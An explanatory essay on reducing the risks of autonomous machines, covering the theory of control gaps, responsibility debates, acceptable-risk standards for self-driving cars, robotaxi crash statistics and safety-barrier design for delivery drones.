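# Safety engineering and social control as ways of reducing the risks of autonomous technologies

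## Control gaps and the four ways of closing them

Safety engineering and social control are two ways of reducing the danger that autonomous technologies, such as self-driving cars, drones and software agents, pose to other people. Safety engineering uses technical measures, mostly fixed at the design stage, to prevent harmful events or limit their effects. Social control uses law or informal pressure to change the rules and circumstances under which people deploy a machine. Both reduce the harm that a machine's poor judgement can do without changing that judgement.

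In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argued that the debate over who is to blame when an autonomous machine causes harm had missed the real problem, which is that some machines expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable. They called this a control gap. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) extended the theory to organisations and listed four ways of closing a control gap. Two of these are safety engineering and social control. The other two try to improve the decisions themselves, by making the machine a moral agent or by giving people meaningful control over it.

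### Machines, agents and the people behind them

In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found failings by both the driver and Uber, which had programmed the system. As Bo recounts in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, prosecutors later charged the driver over the death.

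In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, the safety driver was an operator, someone who takes a direct part in what a machine or organisation does. Uber's engineers were enablers, as are designers, manufacturers and regulators, because they make the operation possible without carrying it out. A car with a safety driver is only semi-autonomous, because it acts independently in some situations and depends on a person in others. An autonomous machine decides and acts without human oversight or intervention, so it has enablers but no operators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks concede that machines that can do this across a wide range of settings are rare, if they exist at all. Full autonomy still matters for the argument, because once the safety driver leaves the car, there is no one at the scene to charge.

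They also distinguish two kinds of agent. A minimal agent has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, an ability they call moral control. A person can lose one part of this ability and keep the other. For example, someone may recognise that they ought to stop but be unable to. In this literature, corporations, universities and states usually count as moral agents, and machines as minimal agents. Readers who doubt that a car can have beliefs can read the word loosely, because the argument requires only that the car acts without a driver and does not understand moral reasons.

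### The case against the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias started the debate in 2004 with an article about machines that learn from experience. When a machine goes wrong, people usually trace the error to its designer, or sometimes to whoever owned or controlled it. Matthias thought that learning undermines this habit, because no programmer specified the learned behaviour. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he framed the problem as a dilemma in which society either accepts machines that will do things for which nobody can answer or gives up the convenience of having them. The dilemma rests on an old principle that people are culpable only for what they control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off on the road. She is blameless provided that she drives responsibly,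 has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that these two conditions contradict each other. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and if there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it. Philosophers call this principle "reason implies can". So wherever blame is fitting, somebody can attribute it, and there is no gap.

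As it stands, the argument proves slightly less than that. The second condition covers only human beings, while the conclusion is that someone or something can take the blame. Both could be true of a corporation that is itself a moral agent and takes the blame in place of its staff. This doesn't matter for machines, because a minimal agent cannot take blame at all.

A better reply for defenders of responsibility gaps is to define the gaps differently. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute to anyone and how much robust intuitions suggest somebody should bear. This definition is coherent, since theories and intuitions often conflict. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow in a footnote that other useful conceptions exist and that their target is the one on which responsibility itself is lacking.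 Their incoherence argument therefore achieves less than its name suggests, and more depends on whether they can explain why so many people feel that blame is missing.

They explain this partly by saying that people are too quick to conclude from a bad outcome that someone deserves blame. A justification, an excuse or an exemption can rule out blame. A man whose mother needs urgent care is justified in breaking his promise to help a friend move house, so he has done nothing wrong. Someone who acts under coercion has an excuse, and a small child is exempt.

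People also overlook blame when it lies further back in the chain of events. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have kept away from the car while he was sober. The person at fault may also be someone other than the one who does the damage. If you sabotage a stranger's car, the crash may well be your fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to an industrial plant where the safety officers and facility managers leave out some crucial safety measures, a machine fails and a worker is injured. The staff on the floor are excused because verifying those measures was not their job, and the blame falls on the officers and managers who enabled the accident. A driverless car has no such staff, but its engineers may still have been negligent. Similarly, companies could not escape blame by using machines as a shield, because anyone who arranges for a machine to do wrong for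 that purpose is to blame for arranging it.

Robert Sparrow, who argued against autonomous weapons in 2007, observed that a human who did what such a weapon might do would immediately be charged with a war crime. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a minimal agent is more like a young child than a soldier, and that young children are not blameworthy for the harm they do. The analogy arguably supports their view in a second way, because people tend to ask where the parents were when a toddler causes an accident.

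Others also reject the gap, for different reasons. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a shortage. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that standing under norms is all or nothing and that systems that work by optimisation have none, so all the responsibility falls on the people who design, deploy and operate them. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the usual focus on knowledge and control a red herring, because individual humans face very similar difficulties with both. Their claim is consistent with the theory of control gaps, which also applies to people.

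### What a control gap is

An agent exhibits a control gap exactly if the causal control it has, in the words of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Causal control is the control a machine in fact exercises over what it does and brings about. The word "emulate" is there for minimal agents, which cannot respond to moral reasons but which engineers can build to behave as if they did. (The 2023 article used the older term "guidance control", from the philosophers John Fischer and Martin Ravizza; the later one switched to "moral control" so as to stay neutral about how exactly that ability works.)

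Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to determine how much control a machine should have. Alcohol has made the drunk driver less able to notice reasons and act on them in time, so he exposes other people to a risk that nobody considers acceptable. A sober driver who has an accident because the sun shone in her eyes, without any negligence or recklessness, may cause equally terrible harm, but she is blameless. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer that an accident of this kind falls within the range of risk that morality permits. They generalise that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses more risk to others than is acceptable for that type of agent. How society should set the acceptable level is a separate question, but they expect it may be lower for machines than for people, since people forgive some flaws as part of the human condition and have no such reason to forgive a machine.

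A control gap can exist long before it causes any harm. A car whose sensors miss cyclists at dusk has a gap from the day it leaves the factory, even if its owner drives only at noon for the first two years. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a gap latent. This is the main practical difference between their theory and a theory of blame, which has little to assess until somebody gets hurt.

They derive a duty of moral control from the link between gaps and risk. This is an obligation to make sure there are no control gaps, since gaps raise risk and tend to produce accidents for which someone is to blame. The duty is second-order because it requires making sure that a first-order obligation, such as not running people over, can be met by the car. People bear this duty for themselves, but for machines it falls on the enablers, divided roughly by what each can change. Designers, engineers and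 manufacturers answer for how the machine is made, regulators answer for whether and where anyone may use it, and local governments shape the roads it drives on. Enablers who neglect the duty are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly to blame for any accident that results.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim that a control gap in an artificial agent will always be due to some failure of its enablers, which seems too strong. A machine that learns might pick up a dangerous habit that no test available at the time could have revealed. It would pose an unacceptable risk, so by their definition it would have a control gap. But its makers could not have known, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves count blameless ignorance as an excuse. They do say that enablers are to blame only "in principle", which leaves room for such a case. Still, this is the case that troubled Matthias in 2004,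 and their answer to it must be that the harm was an accident. They can add that the excuse holds only until the makers learn of the habit, after which leaving it in place is a breach of the duty.

### The four methods and a delivery drone

A control gap exists when the control a machine has (C) is less than the control it needs for its risk to others to be acceptable (N). The gap closes if C rises or N falls, so a machine can become acceptable without getting any better at what it does. The letters are only shorthand, since nobody measures control in units. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list two methods that raise C and two that lower N.

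A drone that delivers parcels in a town might navigate well in open air but cope badly with people who walk under it as it lands.

One way to raise C is to make the drone a moral agent. It would then recognise a child running towards the landing spot as a reason to climb away, and climb away for that reason. No such drone is available, and if the argument in *Agency and Architectural Limits* is right, no system that works by optimisation will ever be a moral agent. The method is more likely to work for organisations, many of which plausibly have moral control already and need only maintain or restore it.

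The more practical way to raise C is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. A drone and its remote pilot form a system, and the aim is for the whole system to behave as a moral agent would. Having a pilot at a screen is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person in the loop may lack the information or options to change anything important, or may not understand what the system can do. They set two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that every outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

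Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain how a machine can meet the tracking condition in small things but fail it in large ones. A self-driving car may yield to each pedestrian and merge at the right moment while ignoring its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a drone might dodge every washing line and still fly over a school playground at break time. Their main concern is with AI agents that handle dozens of messages an hour, where requiring a person to approve each step would defeat the purpose of having the agent. They propose that the person set rules, values and conditions for handing a decision back to a human before the agent starts, and inspect its records afterwards. Human control is hard to distinguish from safety engineering here. A limit is a form of human control if the agent weighs it as one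 of its user's reasons, and safety engineering if the software enforces it whatever the agent decides.

Safety engineering lowers N. The manufacturer can put guards around the drone's rotors, fit a parachute, or have it lower the parcel on a line from a height at which nobody can walk into the drone. Such measures are safety barriers, which may prevent the harmful event or limit its effects. They reduce the harm the drone can do to people without improving its understanding of them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also give examples from organisations, such as trading software with a hard-coded limit on the financial risk an employee can take.

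Social control also lowers N, but without changing the drone. In an example from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a regulator can require drones to keep a certain distance from built-up areas. Delivery firms might also agree to land only in fenced yards. A rule that requires a technical barrier, such as the parachute, is a hybrid measure because it combines social control with safety engineering. At the extreme, rules become what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe as a legal straitjacket, which leaves those who deploy the machine little or no discretion.

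The drone example also shows that lowering N can make a machine less useful, which the inequality does not capture. Having the machine do less can lower N a long way, but a drone that never flies near houses cannot deliver to them. Raising C would let the town keep those deliveries, but nobody may know how to raise it far enough. The choice is often between a method that works but makes the machine less useful and one that would keep it fully useful but might not work.

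### Does a low risk settle who answers for the harm?

The most serious objection concerns the harm that still occurs once the gap is closed. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke, who defend their own solution to the responsibility gap, argue that a low error rate does not turn a wrong into an accident. In their example, an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong. By the same reasoning, a machine's good record does not make the people it harms victims of mere accidents.

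In a footnote, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply to the critics, whom they interpret as saying that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's theory makes a machine admissible as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than a human. They deny that the theory commits them to this, because the standard for machines may well be higher than the standard for people.

That is a fair reply to the objection about admission, but it does not answer the example of the employee. However strict the standard, some risk will remain below it, and the example still applies to whatever harm is left. Their own article offers a stronger reply, which is that the employee, unlike the drone, is a moral agent and can therefore do wrong. Reasoning from her case to the drone's again judges a machine by a human standard.

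The reply works for the drone but not for the people who made it. Suppose the manufacturer's fleet is well within the acceptable level of risk, but an engineer knew of a loose rotor bolt and did not fix it, though the repair would have cost almost nothing. The rotor comes off and injures someone. The engineer is to blame, just as the employee is, yet by the definition there was no control gap, because the fleet's risk was acceptable. Acceptable risk describes a type of machine in use, whereas negligence describes what a particular person did or failed to do, so an acceptable level of risk cannot show that no one was negligent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could meet the difficulty by counting a risk as acceptable only if no one could have removed it at reasonable cost. The loose bolt would then count as a control gap. But the acceptable level would depend on what enablers could have done, so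 it could no longer be a single number for each kind of machine.

Sometimes a drone falls on someone even though no one was negligent. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* contrasts such a victim with someone struck by lightning. Lightning is a natural event, whereas people chose to launch the drone and may thereby have created or raised the danger. Calling both events accidents leaves out that difference. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* also considers the victim's side, examining how people harmed by an AI system can make sense of what happened to them. Baum and colleagues offer what may be the most useful middle position. They argue that the person who deploys an AI agent owes an answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand. Answering here means explaining and justifying oneself to the person harmed, which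 is different from accepting blame. This position is compatible with the theory of control gaps. It would keep the claim that some harm is blameless and give the victim someone to turn to.

Veluwenkamp (2025) has since revised the vocabulary in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*. He still considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective, but he now proposes to replace it with two concepts. An epistemic responsibility gap is the difficulty of finding out who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The first concept brings back into the debate the opacity of algorithms and the division of labour in large organisations, which the 2024 article had set aside as mere obstacles to attributing blame and not the deeper problem. Courts and victims still face these obstacles. Parachutes and no-fly zones do not remove them, but records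 of what the machine did and who made which decisions might do so.

The second concept concerns who has control as well as how much control there is. In the Arizona crash, for example, both the safety driver and the company had failed. A theory that covers only shortfalls in the car would not show whether the driver had been left with a task that belonged to the company.

### Whether a barrier closes a gap or holds it shut

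If safety engineering closes a gap by lowering the control a machine needs, it presumably does so only while the barrier works. For example, if a software fence that keeps the delivery drone out of crowded streets fails, the drone suddenly needs to be capable of much more, even though its actual capabilities haven't changed.

The two formulations give different answers here about whether the gap was ever closed. Suppose the acceptable level is one serious injury per million flights, and the drone causes 0.5 per million when the fence works and 20 per million when it fails. If the fence fails on 1 per cent of flights, the average is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.7 per million. If the gap is a matter of overall risk, it is closed, because this average already includes the failures and is below the acceptable level. If the gap is instead the difference between the control the drone has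 and the control it needs at the time, it is open on one flight in a hundred, when the risk is twenty times the acceptable level.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the two formulations as equivalent and do not discuss a barrier that fails. The overall-risk reading is probably preferable, because on the other reading hardly anything would ever close a gap. Remote pilots fall asleep, and the drunk driver had adequate moral control until he started drinking. But on the overall-risk reading, a gap can reopen. If the fence deteriorates until it fails on 5 per cent of flights, the average climbs to almost 1.5 per million, and the gap is open again even though no one has altered the drone and quite possibly no one has been hurt. The duty of moral control therefore requires an enabler who installs a barrier to keep checking how often it fails for as long as the machine is in use.

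## How much risk is acceptable, and how it is measured

The drone example's limit of one serious injury per million flights is invented. For a real machine, people have to choose the limit and find out whether the machine stays within it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a control gap by reference to acceptable risk, so we can't use their theory to tell whether an actual car or drone has a control gap until both are done. Most of the law and nearly all of the data concern self-driving cars.

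### Absolute and relative safety

In everyday speech, people are safe when nothing threatens them. Engineers call a system safe when it is free of unreasonable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. They treat risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) called the everyday notion absolute and the engineers' notion relative, and looked for both in European rules on automated cars.

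UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but still have a driver to fall back on, while EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no driver within stated conditions. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than the risk from a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The UN regulation also refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so its drafters evidently expected some that are not. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires vehicles to travel to an "acceptably safe standard". It leaves ministers to write the principles that define this standard, provided that the result is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

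Germany's 2022 regulation on autonomous vehicles mixes the two notions. One paragraph obliges the authorities to revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that hazards to life and limb cannot be ruled out. Nobody can rule out such hazards for any vehicle, so read literally, the paragraph would require the authorities to revoke every permit. Another paragraph allows a car that does not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk of local traffic, and an annex calls for tests showing that the car is safer than human-driven ones. A manufacturer could therefore face three different standards in the same regulation. Nolte and colleagues object that absolute wording leaves developers legally exposed whenever they trade safety against mobility, which they have to do because a car that stopped at every doubt would be useless for transport.

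Absolute wording is easier to defend when it applies to a known defect. A regulator who learns that a batch of brakes is cracking should not have to wait for crash statistics before acting. But a rule meant for such cases should mention defects, and the German paragraph covers all hazards.

### Four ways of drawing the line

One standard for acceptable risk, from British safety law, is that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also regards a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, whatever the cost of reducing it, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

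Railway engineers in France and elsewhere instead require a new system to be no worse overall than the one it replaces. A new signalling system, for example, may be worse at one thing if it makes up for this in other ways.

The other two criteria compare the machine with human drivers. One requires it to be better than the average driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The other requires it to be as good as a careful and competent driver. This second criterion is stricter because it excludes those people, and the UN, EU and British rules all use it.

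Suppose a driverless shuttle replaces a bus route and has 3 crashes per million miles. The operator has not fitted a cheap extra sensor that would prevent one crash in ten. These figures are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | No cheap improvement left undone | Fails |
| No worse than the existing system | At most 2.5 crashes per million miles, the record of the buses | Fails |
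| Better than an average human | Fewer than 4 | Passes |
| As good as a careful and competent human | At most 2 | Fails |

Once the operator fits the sensor, the rate falls to 2.7 and the shuttle passes the first test, but it is still worse than the buses. If it replaced private cars with an average record, it would pass the second test as well, even though the shuttle and the risk to someone crossing the road in front of it would be the same.

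The three comparative criteria measure only results, whereas reasonable practicability depends on what the enablers could have done. The engineer in the previous section who left a rotor bolt loose would fail this test, even though the drone's fleet had a good record. But a dangerous machine may pass if nobody knows an affordable way to improve it, which is why the British regulator needs an upper limit. It is probably sensible to use both kinds of criterion, so that a comparison sets the maximum risk for each type of machine and enablers must still make every reasonable improvement below that limit.

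### How much safer the public wants machines to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu tried to measure how much risk the public would accept. They gave 499 people scenarios with different frequencies of traffic deaths and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Some respondents judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones, so nobody compared the two directly. The researchers then calculated which frequencies would be accepted by the same share of respondents for each type of vehicle. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

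Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan studied the psychology behind such demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. They attributed the demands to two familiar biases. People distrust algorithms, and most people believe that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this will expect a car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver to be less safe than their own driving.

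If only biases lie behind the demand that automated cars be much safer than human drivers, the demand does avoidable harm. Each year of delay in approving a car that crashes a fifth less often than people do allows crashes that the car would have prevented. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page of crash statistics from the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, cites a RAND Corporation model in which early deployment of a slightly better system prevented more harm than waiting for a much better one. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as long as the system is in fact better and its early crashes don't turn the public against it.

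The public also has reasons to want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average human driver. Many drivers are safer than average, because drunk and reckless drivers make the average worse. A sober, careful person who switches to a car that is only slightly safer than average may therefore be taking on more risk. Pedestrians are exposed to the car's risk without having chosen it. Unlike one driver's flaw, a software flaw can be present in thousands of cars at once. A wide safety margin also protects against errors in the safety estimate for a new machine. If a car believed to have one-fifth of the human crash rate turned out to crash twice as often as estimated, its rate would still be only two-fifths of the human rate.

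These reasons support a margin of perhaps two to five times, though none of them gives an exact number. They don't support a factor of a hundred, which would keep a car off the road even if it prevented nine deaths in ten. Evidence that people would refuse to ride in a car also doesn't establish whether they want to forbid it to others.

### How many miles it takes

Strict standards are also harder to verify. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. The simplest case is a fleet that has no fatal failures at all. Let r be the failure rate per mile that the manufacturer wants to rule out, and n the number of miles driven. If the true rate were r, and failures happened independently of one another, the probability of seeing none in n miles would be e^(−rn). To be confident to degree C that the true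 rate is lower, this probability must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a worked example from RAND, which uses a US road death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the car was not at fault.

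The same formula gives the mileage needed to demonstrate the levels of safety the public prefers. A fleet would have to drive almost 1.4 billion miles without a death to show that its cars are five times as safe as human drivers, and more than 27 billion to show that they are a hundred times as safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale, and expected existing fleets to need at least decades to drive enough miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so the mileage is now attainable, but most of it came from operating a taxi service, with the public on the road while the evidence accumulated.

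Minor crashes are much more frequent than serious ones, so proportionally fewer miles are needed to show that a car has fewer of them than human drivers do. If human drivers have 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, 750,000 miles without one would be enough to show that a car does better. The strongest statistics on robotaxis are therefore about minor crashes.

Developers can also test a car before it drives on public roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulations and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Detecting a crash rate that high does not take hundreds of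 millions of miles of driving. Such tests can quickly rule out a bad system, but they are much less able to certify a good one, since they may not include the rarest dangers.

### What the robotaxi records show

Robotaxi companies must report even very minor collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, whereas human drivers often don't report theirs. A raw comparison would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed this by reading the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent of 736 crashes. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety,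 which American insurers fund, and was awaiting peer review when it appeared in July 2026.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

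Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance. Waymo reports that, up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than an average human driver would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95 per cent figure implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 predicted from the benchmark. An underlying average of 1 or 8 could easily produce a count of 3 by chance, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published by Waymo's researchers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, is an earlier version of the analysis, based on 56.7 million miles.

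For injury crashes, the insurers' institute also found a reduction of about 80 per cent, but the two calculations start from very different numbers. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo adjusts for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, while the institute averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland. In calculating the robotaxi rate, the institute left out Waymo crashes that seemed too minor to report, while Waymo kept every crash with an alleged injury. Both methods are defensible, and both give the robotaxi a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers. But the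 similar reductions don't confirm either study's crash rates, and combining one study's human rate with the other's robotaxi rate would give a very different result.

Insurance claims avoid some of these difficulties because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, made with Waymo over 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of drivers. Changing the benchmark to the newest human-driven cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids, lowered these reductions by only two points, to 86 and 90 per cent.

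The UN, EU and British standards refer to a careful and competent driver. None of these studies uses that benchmark; they compare automated cars with the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of a driver who is alert, sober and watching the hazard, but it cannot turn the model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Based on the result from the insurers' institute, careful drivers would need a crash rate about 68 per cent below the average to match Waymo's. Some may manage that, but it is a demanding target, so Waymo's cars plausibly meet the stricter criterion on the roads where they have been driving, at least for ordinary crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human one does not make a deployment safe.

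All of this evidence concerns a single company. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that a reasonable person might have reported. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate because it had not released usable mileage data. The operators with the best records have the most reason to publish their mileage, so the available rates may make the industry look safer than it is.

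*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, includes the other operators by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that the government uses for human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. The mix does not show how often crashes happen, however, so an operator with a reassuring mix could still have a very high crash rate.

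### What an average hides

Deaths are the most important outcome and the one that averages measure least well. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in their data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would therefore have had about one chance in three of the same clean record. Waymo acknowledges that its mileage is still too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries. Its engineers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other vehicle. These simulations are informative about the kinds of fatal crash that people cause,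 but they leave out any new kind that a machine might cause.

Injury rates are also flawed because many robotaxis drive around empty, with no passengers to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample. Jang found that among crashes above a severity threshold, 66 per cent of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only cars with people in them. By Jang's estimate, empty cars thus explained about 42 per cent of the apparent difference. Waymo replies that its cars also have far fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, which happens whether or not anyone is aboard. This is a good reply because it shows that the cars avoid violent collisions and don't merely have fewer people in them.

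Software changes cause a deeper problem. The formula for failure-free miles assumes that the same machine drives all of them, but Waymo pools the miles of every release since the service began. A new version may be better or worse than the old one, so strictly speaking its record starts at zero. The fleet covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need almost a year and a half to accumulate 275 million, and no developer leaves its software unchanged for that long. Some of the old evidence still applies, since most updates leave most of the driving as it was, but how much is a matter of engineering judgement and cannot be calculated from crash statistics. Waymo makes that judgement before each release with the help of a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, and uses the crash record afterwards as a check.

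Average risk can also fall while the risk to some people rises. A city whose robotaxis halved total injuries but doubled those to cyclists would pass a test based on the total, though its cyclists would have good reason to object. The early data could not rule out a rise in the risk to cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted three collisions between Waymo cars and cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with an interval from 62 per cent fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's larger sample is more reassuring. By June 2026 its cars had been in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with 93.

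The smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions, where injury crashes fell by 48 per cent. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark and nearly half of those involving Waymo's own cars. Since the other driver usually runs into the robotaxi, part of the remaining danger falls on people driving behind one.

Risk can also concentrate at certain times and places. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and about twice as high when turning. The result for turning seems to conflict with Jang's own, though the two studies asked different questions and Abdel-Aty and Ding included cars that still had a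 driver. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One such crash barely changes a rate per million miles, so a parent at that school could reasonably want risk to be measured differently.

A regulator could respond with a separate limit for each group and situation, but each subdivision leaves less data for each limit. Waymo's benchmark predicts only 93 injury crashes involving pedestrians of any age across the company's entire record, and far fewer would involve children near schools at dusk. For the people a regulator might most want to protect, the formula would again require more miles than anyone has driven.

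## Safety barriers and how they lower risk

Designers of nuclear power plants and oil platforms estimate the risk before construction starts and add safety measures until the estimate is low enough. An accident record can show how safe a plant or platform has been, but it accumulates only while people are at risk, and even a few explosions would be too many. Engineers can follow the same procedure of estimating risk and adding safety measures for a delivery drone or a warehouse robot.

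### From hazards to barriers

The procedure starts with a list of hazards, meaning anything about the machine that could injure someone. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson suggested sorting hazards by the form of energy that does the damage. William Haddon developed this into a general model, in which accidents happen when harmful energy reaches a person with no effective barrier in the way. Haddon also listed ten strategies for reducing harm, which SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, summarises in a report on organisational accidents. They range from never building up the energy to rehabilitating the injured. Haddon argued that the more energy there is, the earlier in this list the countermeasure should come.

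A delivery drone's hazards include its rotors, its battery and its height above the ground. The next step is to trace how each could hurt someone. For example, rain might cause the drone's altitude sensor to give a false reading. The flight software then registers the drone as landed and stops the rotors, and the drone falls and hits a person below.

Most of this sequence has happened. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut down more than 200 feet up during testing, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. A software change had made their lidar, which measures distance with laser light, more sensitive, and in the rain it wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground (DroneDJ, 2025).

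Once engineers have traced a sequence, they try to remove the hazard, which is called inherently safe design. A chemical plant that switches to a non-flammable solvent no longer needs to protect its workers from solvent fires. A drone has to fly, so its manufacturer cannot remove the height, but can make the drone lighter and slower. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that hits someone at half the speed delivers a quarter of the energy. According to SINTEF, the Swedish road authorities apply the same reasoning to speed limits. Where nothing prevents cars and pedestrians from colliding, the limit should be 30 kilometres an hour, because the chance of death climbs steeply above that speed.

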